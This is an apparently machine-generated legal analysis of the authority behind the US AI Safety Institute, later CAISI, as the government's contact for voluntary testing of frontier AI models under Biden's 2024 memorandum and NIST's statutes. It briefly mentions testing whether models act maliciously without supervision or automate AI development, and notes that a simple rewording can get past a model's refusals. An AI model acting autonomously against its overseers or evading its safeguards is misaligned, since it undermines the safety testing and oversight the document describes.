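# The legal authority of the US AI Safety Institute as the government's testing contact for AI developers

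## The institute, the memorandum and how a US agency gets its powers

The US AI Safety Institute was an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its staff evaluated advanced AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and wrote guidance for the companies that build them. On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, that made the institute the government's primary point of contact for developers willing to let officials test their models before and after release. Congress had not passed a law creating the institute, and its staff had no power to make a developer hand over a model.

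Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A year later President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum. The office survived both events, so it must have had a basis other than the memorandum.

### Standards and rules

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. NIST maintains the reference measurements that American laboratories and manufacturers use to calibrate their instruments, and it publishes technical guidance on subjects such as computer security. It does not regulate AI companies, because Congress has not given it the power to write rules that bind them or to penalise those that break the rules. It cannot fine an AI developer or hold back its product. Its best-known publication on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The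 Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* describes the framework as "a voluntary tool".

A NIST text becomes binding only when somebody with legal power adopts it. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October, set out one way to do this. It directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. White House officials were then to coordinate steps by the agencies with authority over that infrastructure to make all or part of the guidelines mandatory.

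### How the institute began

In section 4.1 of the White House's 2023 order, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director" of NIST, to produce several things within 270 days. These included a generative AI companion to the risk framework and an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm, as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST was also to write procedures to help developers carry out "red-teaming", a structured search for a system's flaws in which testers often act as attackers, and to help make test environments available.

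The order does not mention the institute by name. It gives Commerce a list of tasks but does not create a new office there, although it explicitly creates other bodies. Section 12 begins "There is established" and sets up a White House AI Council, with a chair and a list of members. Biden also used the order to direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services to set up an AI task force.

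The Department of Commerce announced the institute two days later. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates the announcement to 1 November 2023, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris were taking part in the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The Department of Commerce (2023) said that it would establish the institute through NIST to support its responsibilities under the order, and that the institute would work with its British counterpart. The announcement cited no statute. It also went slightly beyond the order. In section 4.1, Biden had asked NIST mostly for guidance on how to evaluate models, and had told the Department of Energy to build its own tools for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Commerce gave its new institute the lead in the government's work on AI safety, "particularly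 for evaluating the most advanced AI models".

Officials gave slightly different accounts of who created the institute. In a statement released for the AI summit in Seoul, the Department of Commerce wrote that NIST had launched it at Biden's direction. A year after the order, the department said that it had itself "established, staffed and stood up" the institute. The two accounts are compatible, since a department can act on a president's wishes, but they point to different legal acts. The release in which Raimondo named the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, is inconsistent about timing. In one sentence the institute "will be established" at NIST, and two sentences later it "was established" there. That is probably just press-office drafting, though it is harder to be so vague about an office when a statute fixes its name and founding date. In the same release, Kelly tied the institute's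 work to the order and said her first priority would be the tasks Biden had assigned to NIST.

### Four things an office can rest on

American officials need legal authority to act. Some of it comes from the Constitution, and most of the rest is statutory authority, which Congress grants by passing laws. An office within an agency may have its own statutory authority or rely on the agency's. An office's powers can have four kinds of legal support, and most offices have more than one.

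An office has the most secure legal basis when Congress creates it by name in a statute and lists its duties there. For example, Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, in 1914, and a president cannot abolish it by executive order. Writing an existing office into law in this way is called codification, and the institute had not been codified by the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that June to put the office into law.

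Far more often, Congress gives a department general functions and lets its head decide how to organise the work. Biden's AI Safety and Security Board is an example. The White House's order bases the board on section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up advisory committees. That general power covers the board even though Congress was not thinking about AI boards in 2002. The drawback is that a body set up this way has no more authority than its parent, so if NIST may not compel a company to do something, an office inside NIST may not do so either.

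An agency also needs an appropriation, which is an act of Congress that lets it spend public funds, usually for one year and for stated purposes. Without one, even a lawful office cannot pay staff. In the 2023 order, Biden told the Secretary of Energy to draw up a plan for AI testing facilities and to carry it out "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations", so building the facilities depended on funding from Congress. An appropriation can also be a sign that Congress knows about an office and is willing to pay for it. It is weaker evidence of what the office may do, because a budget line seldom defines anyone's powers.

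The last source of authority is an instruction from the president or the head of a department. Biden established the White House AI Council this way, in an order that cites no particular statute for it. An instruction can be given quickly and without a vote, but the next president can withdraw it just as quickly. It can assign work to an office and require other offices to cooperate, but it cannot create a power over private companies that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted.

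### Executive orders, memoranda and regulations

An executive order, one of several forms of presidential instruction, is a signed, numbered directive to the executive branch. The government publishes it in the *Federal Register*, its official journal. The president issues it under powers from the Constitution or from statutes, but does not always name the statute.

A national security memorandum is a similar directive for defence, intelligence and related matters, and it can be partly secret. Such memoranda were called NSMs under Biden and are called NSPMs under Trump. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), with which Trump replaced Biden's AI memorandum, is addressed to fifteen senior officials and provides for a classified annex. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Center for Strategic and International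 Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that officials told its analysts that early strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space had inspired Biden's memorandum. The analysts give the example of NSC-68, a 1950 paper that recommended a large build-up of nuclear and conventional arms. According to them, the main stated purpose of Biden's memorandum was to give federal agencies a clear policy and specific tasks.

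Biden directed officials to "coordinate" efforts to streamline permitting for the power plants and data centres that AI requires. CSIS read the word "coordinate" as an admission that Congress and state and local governments held much of the authority over budgets and regulatory reform. CSIS was discussing infrastructure, but the same limit applied to the institute. Biden could use a memorandum to tell Commerce what to do with its existing authority and money, but not to increase either.

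Section 8 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". It also states that the memorandum is not intended to create any right enforceable against the government in court. The 2023 order and Trump's 2026 memorandum end with nearly the same clauses. Almost every such directive includes them, but here they meant that a developer could not have sued the institute for failing to act as its contact, and that the institute could not have cited the memorandum as a source of power that NIST otherwise lacked.

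A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under a power delegated by Congress, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments, and it binds people outside the government. In his 2023 order, Biden wanted American cloud-computing companies to report when foreign customers used their machines to train large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. He directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring these reports, instead of simply ordering the companies to make them. For authority, he cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute that gives presidents economic powers in a declared emergency. By contrast, the 2024 memorandum's provisions on the institute's testing name no power to compel developers and call the testing "voluntary".

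### A short timeline

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the executive order on AI, EO 14110, and gives tasks to Commerce and NIST.
- 1 November 2023: Commerce announces the institute.
- 29 August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI's agreements with the institute become public. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they provide for access to major new models before and after release.
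- 24 October 2024: Biden signs the memorandum that makes the institute the primary point of contact.
- 20 January 2025: Trump returns to office and revokes the 2023 order.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick announces the change of name, in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an executive order with a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, those near the cutting edge of performance, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) recounts.
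- 5 June 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum.

The order of events suggests that the memorandum did not give the institute its job. The two developer agreements came eight weeks before it. Biden wrote in the memorandum that it fulfilled a directive in his 2023 order, but the memorandum stayed in force for sixteen months after Trump revoked the order. The office still existed after both documents were gone, although in November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

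### Which support carried the contact role?

People who welcomed the memorandum in 2024 described its effect in terms that are easy to mistake for synonyms. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) says the memorandum "formally designates" the institute as industry's primary port of contact. An unnamed senior official quoted by CSIS called it "a formal charter" for the institute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, used the phrase "formally authorizes" in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024).

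The terms "designate," "charter" and "authorize" have different legal meanings. To designate an office is to choose it for a task, and a president can do that if the office already has the authority the task requires. A charter is ordinarily a founding document, so the term fits badly with an institute that had already been running for most of a year. "Authorize" is the strongest of the three terms and the most doubtful. It suggests either that NIST could not lawfully have served as the contact until Biden gave permission, or that his permission would have been enough even if NIST's own statutes had not allowed the work. The first reading is hard to reconcile with the agreements of August 2024, and the second is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's closing clauses.

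The institute had no statute of its own, which leaves three of the four supports: NIST's general functions, the money Congress provided, and instructions from the president or a department head. Biden gave his instructions in the memorandum. Commerce later continued the role in its own name. In June 2025, as Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation noted (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), the department declared that the renamed office would still be industry's "primary point of contact". How much of the contact role could Commerce and NIST have sustained without the president?

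## What "primary point of contact" meant in the memorandum

The phrase "primary point of contact" suggests a broader role than the one Biden set out in section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He instructed the institute to arrange tests with developers, run some of the tests itself, collect other agencies' results and pass warnings to companies. He left several kinds of testing with other agencies.

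### Arranging tests and running them

The first sentence of subsection (c) directed Commerce, "acting through" the institute, to serve as the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers "to facilitate" voluntary testing of frontier models before and after public release. Strictly speaking, the duty fell on the department, and the institute was to carry it out.

The words "to facilitate" give the contact a purpose. A developer would go to the institute, for example, to agree on how government testers could get access to a model. The sentence does not cover the developer's other business with the federal government, such as visas for its engineers or licences to export its products.

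Biden then separately told Commerce to build "an enduring capability to lead" voluntary, unclassified safety testing before deployment, on behalf of the whole government. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", roughly what a model can do without human supervision. Where appropriate, they were also to cover risks to civil rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, highlighted the word "enduring", contrasting it with the many one-time reports and initiatives in the 2023 order. His comment appears in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of staff comments on the memorandum.

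The institute was the contact for tests both before and after release, but Biden's instruction that Commerce lead testing covered only tests before release. If another agency wanted a developer's help to test a model already released, the institute was supposed to arrange that help but would not necessarily run the test.

Biden left some doubt about which models counted as frontier models. He referred to public benchmarks and similar assessments of performance, but he set no threshold of size or computing power and didn't say who would decide borderline cases. This ambiguity probably mattered little while testing was voluntary. For guidance and warnings, he instead used "dual-use foundation model", a term from the 2023 order defined by a model's size and its potential for serious harm. A model a generation behind the frontier could still meet that definition.

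Subsection (e) gave the institute specific tasks with deadlines. Within 180 days, by 22 April 2025, it was to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. Testers would check whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously without supervision, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. Two models was a modest target because, as the government technology news site FedScoop pointed out, the institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute also had to write guidance for developers and develop or recommend benchmarks.

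The institute was to report to the president by July 2025, and at least once a year after that, on what the tests had found, whether it had thought any fixes necessary and whether they had worked. The report would go through the national security adviser. Biden did not require the institute to publish it or send it to Congress.

### What other agencies kept

Biden divided the testing by subject and by whether it was classified. He also left agencies in charge of testing models they might buy or use themselves.

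| What the test is for | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The institute | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The institute | No single lead; Energy, Homeland Security and the institute plan them together |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Department of Energy | Department of Energy |
| Autonomy | The institute | No agency named |
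| Suitability for an agency's purchase | The agency buying | The agency buying |
| Use by the government for national security | The agency considering the use | The agency considering the use |

The nuclear exception is the clearest. The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and few people outside them could judge whether a model's answer about a warhead was correct. Once the department received a frontier model at the right classification level, it had 30 days to complete an initial evaluation. It also had to send the president its own annual assessment and recommend whether corrective action was needed. The institute had no role in that assessment except through agencies' general duty to coordinate with it.

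The institute would run unclassified tests for cyber risks, and the NSA, which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, had 120 days to develop rapid classified ones. CNAS's Withers thought the classified tests were necessary because a model often becomes much more capable when it can draw on good, specialised data, and governments hold much of the data relevant to national security. A test without those data could therefore underestimate what a hostile state might do with the model.

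Subsection (d) has two further exceptions. Agencies could go on testing models they were thinking of buying, even before public release. The institute also had no responsibility for evaluating systems for the government's own national security use. This second exception depends on the purpose of the test, so the institute could test a model for its usefulness to terrorists while the Pentagon tested the same model for military use. The law firm Covington's summary, that the institute's testing responsibilities did not apply to AI systems used for national security purposes, is therefore slightly too broad.

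In return, subsection (f)(i) required every agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI systems to share the results with the institute within 30 days of completing them, subject to the rules on classified and controlled information. This was the strongest obligation to the institute that Biden placed on other agencies, but they did not have to show it their plans or get its approval before testing.

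### When another agency finds the danger

Suppose a developer gives the NSA access to an unreleased model. On 1 March the NSA finishes testing and finds that the model can break into hospital networks with very little human help. The developer plans to release the model on 20 March. Who tells the developer about this finding, and what must the developer do?

Subsection (e)(iv) applies when the institute "or another agency" determines that a dual-use foundation model could be used to harm public safety significantly. The NSA could therefore reach that conclusion without the institute's agreement. The institute would still be the primary point of contact through which the government gave the developer the finding and any recommendations for reducing the risk.

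The timing is less satisfactory, because the NSA has until 31 March, eleven days after the release, to share its results with the institute, and section 3.3 sets no deadline for passing the warning on. Biden did ask for feedback to developers before deployment, but only on the institute's own early tests. In practice someone would surely call the developer sooner, and the word "primary" leaves the NSA free to do so itself. But the NSA would still comply with the memorandum if it took the full 30 days.

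Secrecy could cause more trouble. If the finding depends on a classified method of attack, the NSA may have to remove details before sending the results to the institute, and the institute may have to remove more before speaking to engineers without security clearances. Section 3.3 has no procedure for turning a classified finding into a warning that a company can use. A developer will find it hard to fix its model if it learns that the model is dangerous but not how.

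The memorandum requires nothing of the developer, which may repair the model, delay it, or release it on 20 March as planned. Any duty to hold the model back would have to come from another law or from a contract. The institute could tell the president in its next annual report that it had considered a fix necessary, but the model might have been on sale for months by then.

The case is less clear if the NSA was testing the model because it wanted to buy it. Subsection (d) protects the agency's freedom to run the test, but Biden did not specify whether the 30-day rule covers the results. I would not read the exception as exempting the results, because sharing them does not stop an agency from testing.

 

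### Regulator, licensor, gatekeeper, coordinator

The institute, like NIST, was not a regulator, but its guidance had some force inside the government. Agencies that released their own models trained largely on biological or chemical data had to adopt the institute's safety guidance where feasible. Before the launch, a reporter in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of* (2024) asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' voluntary commitments "ironclad". A senior official replied that discussions with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum focused on the government's own commitments.

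The institute had no licensing power over AI models, unlike the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. Section 3.3 contains no pass mark, and a developer that refused a test or did badly in one could still release its model.

AI companies also had contacts in government outside the institute. In the memorandum, Biden told the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to seek regular contact with AI companies and investors to understand new capabilities. When he launched the memorandum, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that people across government would work more closely with developers to give them timely information about cyber threats and foreign spying (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). A company could expect to hear directly from intelligence officials if a foreign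 service was trying to steal its models.

The memorandum gave the institute limited influence over other agencies. They had to carry out their classified evaluations "in coordination with" Commerce, which obliged them to consult it but gave the institute no right to overrule the NSA or direct the Energy Department's staff. Biden also created a coordination group for AI in national security systems. Its co-chairs came from the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce was not among the eleven founding members, though other agencies on an existing security committee could join. The omission matters less because the group dealt with the government's own systems, but it does show that Biden did not put the institute in charge of AI policy across the security agencies.

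The institute set up its own forum, the TRAINS taskforce, in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes how it brought together experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health to work on testing models for national security risks. Agencies in such a taskforce can pool knowledge while each keeps control of its own people.

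### How others described the role

Several contemporary descriptions made the role sound larger. The White House fact sheet called the institute the "primary port of contact" for industry as a whole, rather than for "private sector AI developers", and omitted the reference to testing. Taken literally, this description conflicts with the promise in the same fact sheet that other parts of the government would give developers security information.

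Journalists and lawyers repeated the broader account of the institute's role. Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) used the officials' phrase "formal charter" as a plain description of the memorandum. The law firm Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024) referred to the institute's "coronation" and quoted the opening sentence of subsection (c), but stopped just before the words "to facilitate voluntary".

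The Future of Life Institute used a doubtful verb, "authorizes", but its phrase "for AI evaluations" described the subject of the contact role more accurately than the White House had. CSIS also limited the role to testing and evaluation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the AI Safety Institute the "primary conduit" for recommendations on reducing risk, which fits subsection (e)(iv) well.

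The division of testing was unclear, although few of these commentators said so. They and the agencies summarised it differently, above all on chemical and biological weapons. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024), published by the legal site Lawfare, lists these weapons among the subjects of the institute's voluntary tests. Its next paragraph describes the Department of Homeland Security as responsible for chemical and biological threats. In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, the Department of Energy describes itself as responsible for coordinating assessments of such threats across the government.

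Each account has some basis in the memorandum. The institute was responsible for the unclassified tests. Homeland Security was to supply threat information and advice for the classified ones, and Energy was to set up a pilot project with facilities for running them. All three had to produce a joint plan within 210 days. But Biden put nobody in charge of the classified work as a whole. A developer worried about what its model could reveal about pathogens would have known to call the institute first, but could reasonably have been unsure which agency would make the final decision.

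### The case for a civilian contact

That convenience was part of the argument for the arrangement. Without a common contact, a company might have had to negotiate separately with the NSA, the Energy Department and Homeland Security over access to the same model. Sullivan stressed that private companies, not the government, were leading the development of AI. Officials therefore had to learn from them, and he said the institute was doing so daily. He also argued that testing would speed up the adoption of AI, since people are slower to use a system if they doubt its reliability. Parrish and colleagues reported that the technology trade association ITI welcomed the institute's prominent role and expected it to foster cooperation between companies and the government.

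Biden warned in section 3.3 that other countries might mistake classified tests of chemical and biological risks for work on weapons. A standards agency that runs unclassified tests is less likely to arouse that suspicion than an intelligence service. This is another argument for making a civilian agency the primary point of contact, although Biden did not give it as a reason for choosing the institute.

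A civilian contact may not know enough. If Withers was right about classified data, some of the most worrying results would come from agencies whose secrets the institute could not freely pass on, and the quality of its warnings would depend on what those agencies released. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri doubted that agencies would follow the memorandum's call for a coordinated approach without years of pressure from the top. He wrote in CNAS's comments that many of them resist reform, and noted that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on the next administration. The earliest deadline in section 3.3, which gave the NSA and the Energy Department 120 days to develop their tests, fell on 21 February, a month after Biden left office.

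## What NIST's statutes allowed the institute to do

The institute's legal authority was strongest where Congress had already given NIST the power it needed. The two most important provisions are in title 15 of the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes. Section 272 sets out NIST's general functions. Section 278h-1 deals only with AI. Congress added it on 1 January 2021, in the defence authorisation act for that fiscal year, nearly three years before Commerce announced the institute. Neither section mentions testing an AI model before its release, so anyone defending the institute's work had to rely on broader language in the statutes.

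### What NIST must do and what it may do

American statutes usually use "shall" for a duty and "may" for a permission. Subsection (a) of 278h-1 uses "shall", so NIST has to advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI in general. It also has to support a framework for reducing risks, technical standards for trustworthy AI, and standards for detecting bias in training data and applications. Later in the section, Congress told NIST's director to develop the AI Risk Management Framework and to write guidance on sharing and documenting data.

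NIST's statutes permit but do not require almost everything that resembles the institute's testing. Subsection (b) allows the director to support measurement research, best practices and voluntary standards. The possible subjects include the "safety and robustness" of AI systems, benchmarks, the documentation of models, and any other area that the director considers critical to trustworthy AI. The director may also sign contracts and cooperative research agreements. In 2022 Congress added a power to set up testbeds, or environments for experiments, including experiments on what makes AI systems fail or leaves them open to attack.

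Section 278h-1 required the director to work on the risk framework. It permitted but did not require the institute to test frontier models, so a director could decline to start testing, or later stop it, without neglecting a duty under that section.

One item in subsection (b) allows the director to "support one or more institutes" to advance measurement science and guidelines for trustworthy AI. These are the institutes in section 9431(b), research centres that universities and other bodies run with federal grants. The item does not cover the AI Safety Institute, which was a government office.

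Section 272 is older and much broader. The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) lists thirteen functions and 32 activities. Some have little to do with AI, such as the study of fire-resistant building materials. Others are more closely related and allow NIST to develop methods for testing systems, advise government and industry on technical problems, and do research in computer science. The final item allows activities similar to the ones listed. NIST treats these two lists as its "programmatic authorities", the legal basis for its programmes.

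Congress introduced the functions by authorising the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director, to take "all actions necessary and appropriate", but those actions must serve the purposes of NIST's statute. Section 271 of the U.S. Code gives those purposes as making American industry more competitive and providing the measurements, calibrations and quality assurance techniques on which commerce and public safety depend. These purposes give NIST good reason to measure dangerous things accurately, but they hardly amount to a general mandate to protect the public.

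### The argument for testing

The statutory case for the institute's testing has four premises:

- NIST may do measurement research on AI.
- Testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities is research of that kind.
- NIST may make contracts to obtain access to the model.
- The Secretary of Commerce may organise an office inside NIST to do the work.

If all of them hold, the institute could lawfully test a model with its developer's consent, and it needed no memorandum to do so. How well they hold depends on the activity. A body like the institute might publish a benchmark, test whether a model can help with biological weapons, or advise a developer to delay a release, and the statutes fit some of these activities much better than others.

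NIST's authority to do measurement research is hard to dispute. Section 272 allows NIST itself to "perform research to develop standards and test methods" for the effective use of computers, so this authority doesn't depend on whether "support" in section 278h-1(b) means more than paying other people to do research.

NIST needs little legal authority to publish a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Congress named benchmarks for "safety assurance" in section 278h-1, and section 272 lets NIST publish technical data that matter to industry or the public and are not available elsewhere. Publishing benchmarks is about as close as AI work gets to NIST's traditional work, since NIST supplies a reference measure and others decide whether to use it. The institute could have published them without the cooperation of any AI company.

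The research power does not authorize the institute to advise a developer to delay a release. Such advice might be based on measurements, but giving it is a separate act that needs its own authority.

### When a test counts as research

The statute supports testing a particular company's model less clearly than it supports research. Under section 272, NIST may develop "methods for testing materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems", but developing a method is different from using it to check a company's product. Congress tended to name the particular items it wanted NIST to examine. For example, NIST may test and certify measuring apparatus, and it may evaluate promising inventions that inventors and small companies submit. The provision on inventions does not seem to cover a company as large as OpenAI.

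NIST's authority to develop test methods can be read to include testing real models, because a method is of little use until someone has tried it on one. Researchers who want to know whether a method works on the most capable systems need access to those systems. The testbed power supports this reading, because a testbed for studying how AI systems fail must include AI systems. Congress also did not limit this work to released models, and whether a model has been released does not matter for measurement.

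NIST may also work for individual companies. Section 273, the U.S. Code's *Functions; for whom exercised* (2024), allows it to exercise its functions for firms in manufacturing "or other pursuits requiring the use of standards". Congress presumably had in mind companies with instruments to calibrate, but an AI developer that measures its models against NIST's benchmarks fits the wording reasonably well.

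This defence is strongest when NIST learns something about testing from running the tests. If the institute ran one fixed set of tests on every new model, gave the results to the developer and the White House, and never published or improved the method, it would be providing an inspection service, which would be hard to call research. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden moved slightly towards such a service by asking for a lasting capability to lead testing before deployment, although he also asked for guidance and benchmarks. NIST could rely on its power to undertake "similar" activities, but that is weaker support than a specific grant.

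Testers might ask a model to help them produce a dangerous pathogen, but neither section mentions weapons. The closest wording in 278h-1 is "safety and robustness". Congress's examples of this are verification, validation, security, control and the ability to withstand unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks. Most of these concern whether a system behaves as its makers intend.

Whether the statute covers a test depends on how the testers run it. If the developer has trained its model to refuse harmful requests and the testers try to trick it into answering, they are measuring its resistance to adversarial attacks, which the text clearly covers. If they instead use a version without safeguards and measure how much it can help with those requests, the model is working properly and the danger comes from the user. The statute covers this test only if "safety" includes safety from misuse.

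There are decent grounds for reading it that way. In 278h-1(c), Congress told NIST to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthy AI, including safety. It would be odd to hold an agency to the narrowest meaning of a term it was told to define. The director may also add research areas if they are critical to the development and deployment of trustworthy AI. So the test is probably lawful, but its legality depends on an official's judgement about what makes AI trustworthy, because Congress made no decision about AI and biological weapons in either section.

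NIST at least had scientists for the work. The Department of Commerce's order on NIST's internal structure, *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2020), describes one of NIST's laboratories as the national reference laboratory for measurements in the chemical, biological and material sciences. Expertise is not legal authority, but it adds credibility to the claim that NIST was measuring something.

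### Advice about a release

In section 272, Congress authorised NIST to "advise government and industry on scientific and technical problems". If a simple rewording gets past a model's refusals, the institute can tell the developer and suggest a fix. Telling the developer to wait until the fix works goes only slightly further, and most engineers would probably regard it as ordinary technical advice.

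The legal position is different if no repair is expected soon and the institute thinks the model is too dangerous to release this year. Somebody then has to weigh the danger against the model's benefits and decide how much risk the public should bear, which measurements can inform but not settle. Congress did not give NIST that decision in either section. In section 272, it asked NIST to help industry bring new products to market faster, which fits poorly with a request to hold one back. But in the same passage, it also asked NIST to help ensure that products are reliable.

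An official who gave such advice would not violate any prohibition. The legal authority for giving it is weak, but that causes little trouble as long as the developer is free to ignore the advice.

Congress can give Commerce authority over a product by statute, as it did in 1988 for the safety marking of toy and imitation guns. The Department of Commerce's order *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2016) passes the Secretary's functions under that statute to NIST's director. Neither section 272 nor section 278h-1 contains a comparable provision for AI models.

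### Access by contract

Congress gave NIST the power to make contracts in both sections. NIST may enter into contracts, including cooperative research and development arrangements, on terms it considers appropriate. In 2022 Congress added "other transactions" to the list in section 272. These are flexible agreements outside the usual government contracts and grants, and Congress required Commerce to report on their use every year. The 2016 order separately confirms that NIST may sign CRADAs, the statutory contracts between a federal laboratory and an outside party.

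The institute could often publish a benchmark without a contract. But it would need the developer's cooperation to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make biological weapons, because the model is on the company's computers. An agreement with the developer could also leave time for the institute's advice, for instance by setting a date before release for testers to report their findings.

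However, both sections limit NIST's agreements to work that furthers the purposes Congress had set. If testing a model for dangerous knowledge fell outside NIST's functions, a developer's agreement would not authorize it. Congress made a small drafting error in section 278h-1 by referring to the purposes of "this division". The Code's editors think it probably meant the part of the 2021 act that dealt with AI. The error matters little, because NIST can use the contract power in section 272 instead.

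### Limits that Congress wrote for cybersecurity

In 2014, Congress directed NIST to support voluntary, industry-led standards to reduce cyber risks to critical infrastructure, and in section 272(e) it put two kinds of limit on that work. Congress left those limits out of the AI section, and developers had a particular reason to care about the omission.

The work is voluntary because NIST may not require companies to use specific solutions or products, or to design their products in a particular way. In addition, no federal, state, tribal or local agency may use information that a company gives NIST for this work to regulate anyone. A power company can therefore describe its weaknesses to NIST without giving its regulator evidence to use against it, although any separate duty to report to the regulator still applies.

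Congress applied only some of these limits to AI. The risk management framework under 278h-1 must be voluntary and may not require the use of specific information or communications technology products or services. The other two bans on prescribing solutions and designs have no equivalent for AI, and the ban Congress did copy applies to the framework, not to the institute's tests or advice.

| Limit | Cybersecurity standards work, 272(e) | AI, 278h-1 |
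|---|---|---|
| No requirement to use specific products | Yes | Yes, for the risk framework |
| No requirement to use specific solutions | Yes | None |
| No requirement to design products in a particular way | Yes | None |
| No regulatory use of information that companies share | Yes | None |

The cybersecurity protection covers information for developing industry-led standards. Testing whether one unreleased AI model can attack a power grid seems too far from that purpose for the protection to apply, unless the institute designed the test to help develop such standards. The developer might still argue that its information served NIST's work on infrastructure, but a developer whose model was tested for biological weapons could not make that argument.

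The missing protection for information has more practical effect than the missing bans on requirements, because NIST has no power to impose requirements on AI companies anyway. Section 278h-1 does not stop the institute from passing a developer's test results to a regulator, or stop the regulator from using them. A developer would have to look for protection in general trade secret laws or in its agreement with the institute, which helps explain why the terms of those agreements were so important. The gap is also awkward for an office that depended on companies volunteering bad news about their own products.

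### An office without its own statute

Congress has named some of NIST's units in the agency's statute. The Fire Research Center, for example, has its own section. The AI Safety Institute has no section, but the Secretary of Commerce did not need one to organise an office.

The Secretary's power to organise the department dates from *Reorganization Plan No. 5 of 1950*, which President Harry Truman sent to Congress. Under the law of the time, such a plan took effect unless Congress rejected it, and this one took effect that May. It transferred nearly all the functions of Commerce's officers and agencies to the Secretary, who may authorise any officer, agency or employee of the department to perform them. The Secretary may also move staff, property and unspent funds within the department to carry this out. Later Secretaries used the plan. A note to the Code, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile,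 describes how internal reorganisations redistributed the work of Commerce's Bureau of Foreign and Domestic Commerce.

Congress gives authority to the Secretary, who delegates it to the NIST director under the 2016 order, and the director can delegate it to any NIST employee. An institute set up through this delegation can have its own director, budget and name without an act of Congress, but it can work on benchmarks, biological tests and advice on releases only as far as NIST's own authority allows.

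The 2020 order shows how easily NIST's internal structure can change. In it, NIST's director created an Office of Advanced Manufacturing and abolished the Center for Nanoscale Science and Technology, with the approval of the department's chief financial officer, although the order still contains an entry for the abolished center. The order does not mention the AI Safety Institute, which did not yet exist. The Department of Commerce lists no revision of the order in 2025, when the institute was renamed and NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the renamed center would continue to operate within the agency.

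The 2016 and 2020 orders, where one would normally look for the institute's duties, do not describe them. This omission does not make the institute unlawful, because Truman's plan lets the Secretary make whatever provisions seem appropriate and does not prescribe a form for them.

Under the U.S. Code's *Notice to Congress*, the Secretary must notify the responsible committees at least 15 days before a major reorganisation of NIST, defined as one that reassigns more than 25 percent of its employees. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* put NIST's staff at about 3,400 in early 2024. On that figure, the requirement applied only to reorganisations that reassigned more than about 850 people. The new institute, which was still naming its leaders, was far below that threshold.

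### The first $10 million

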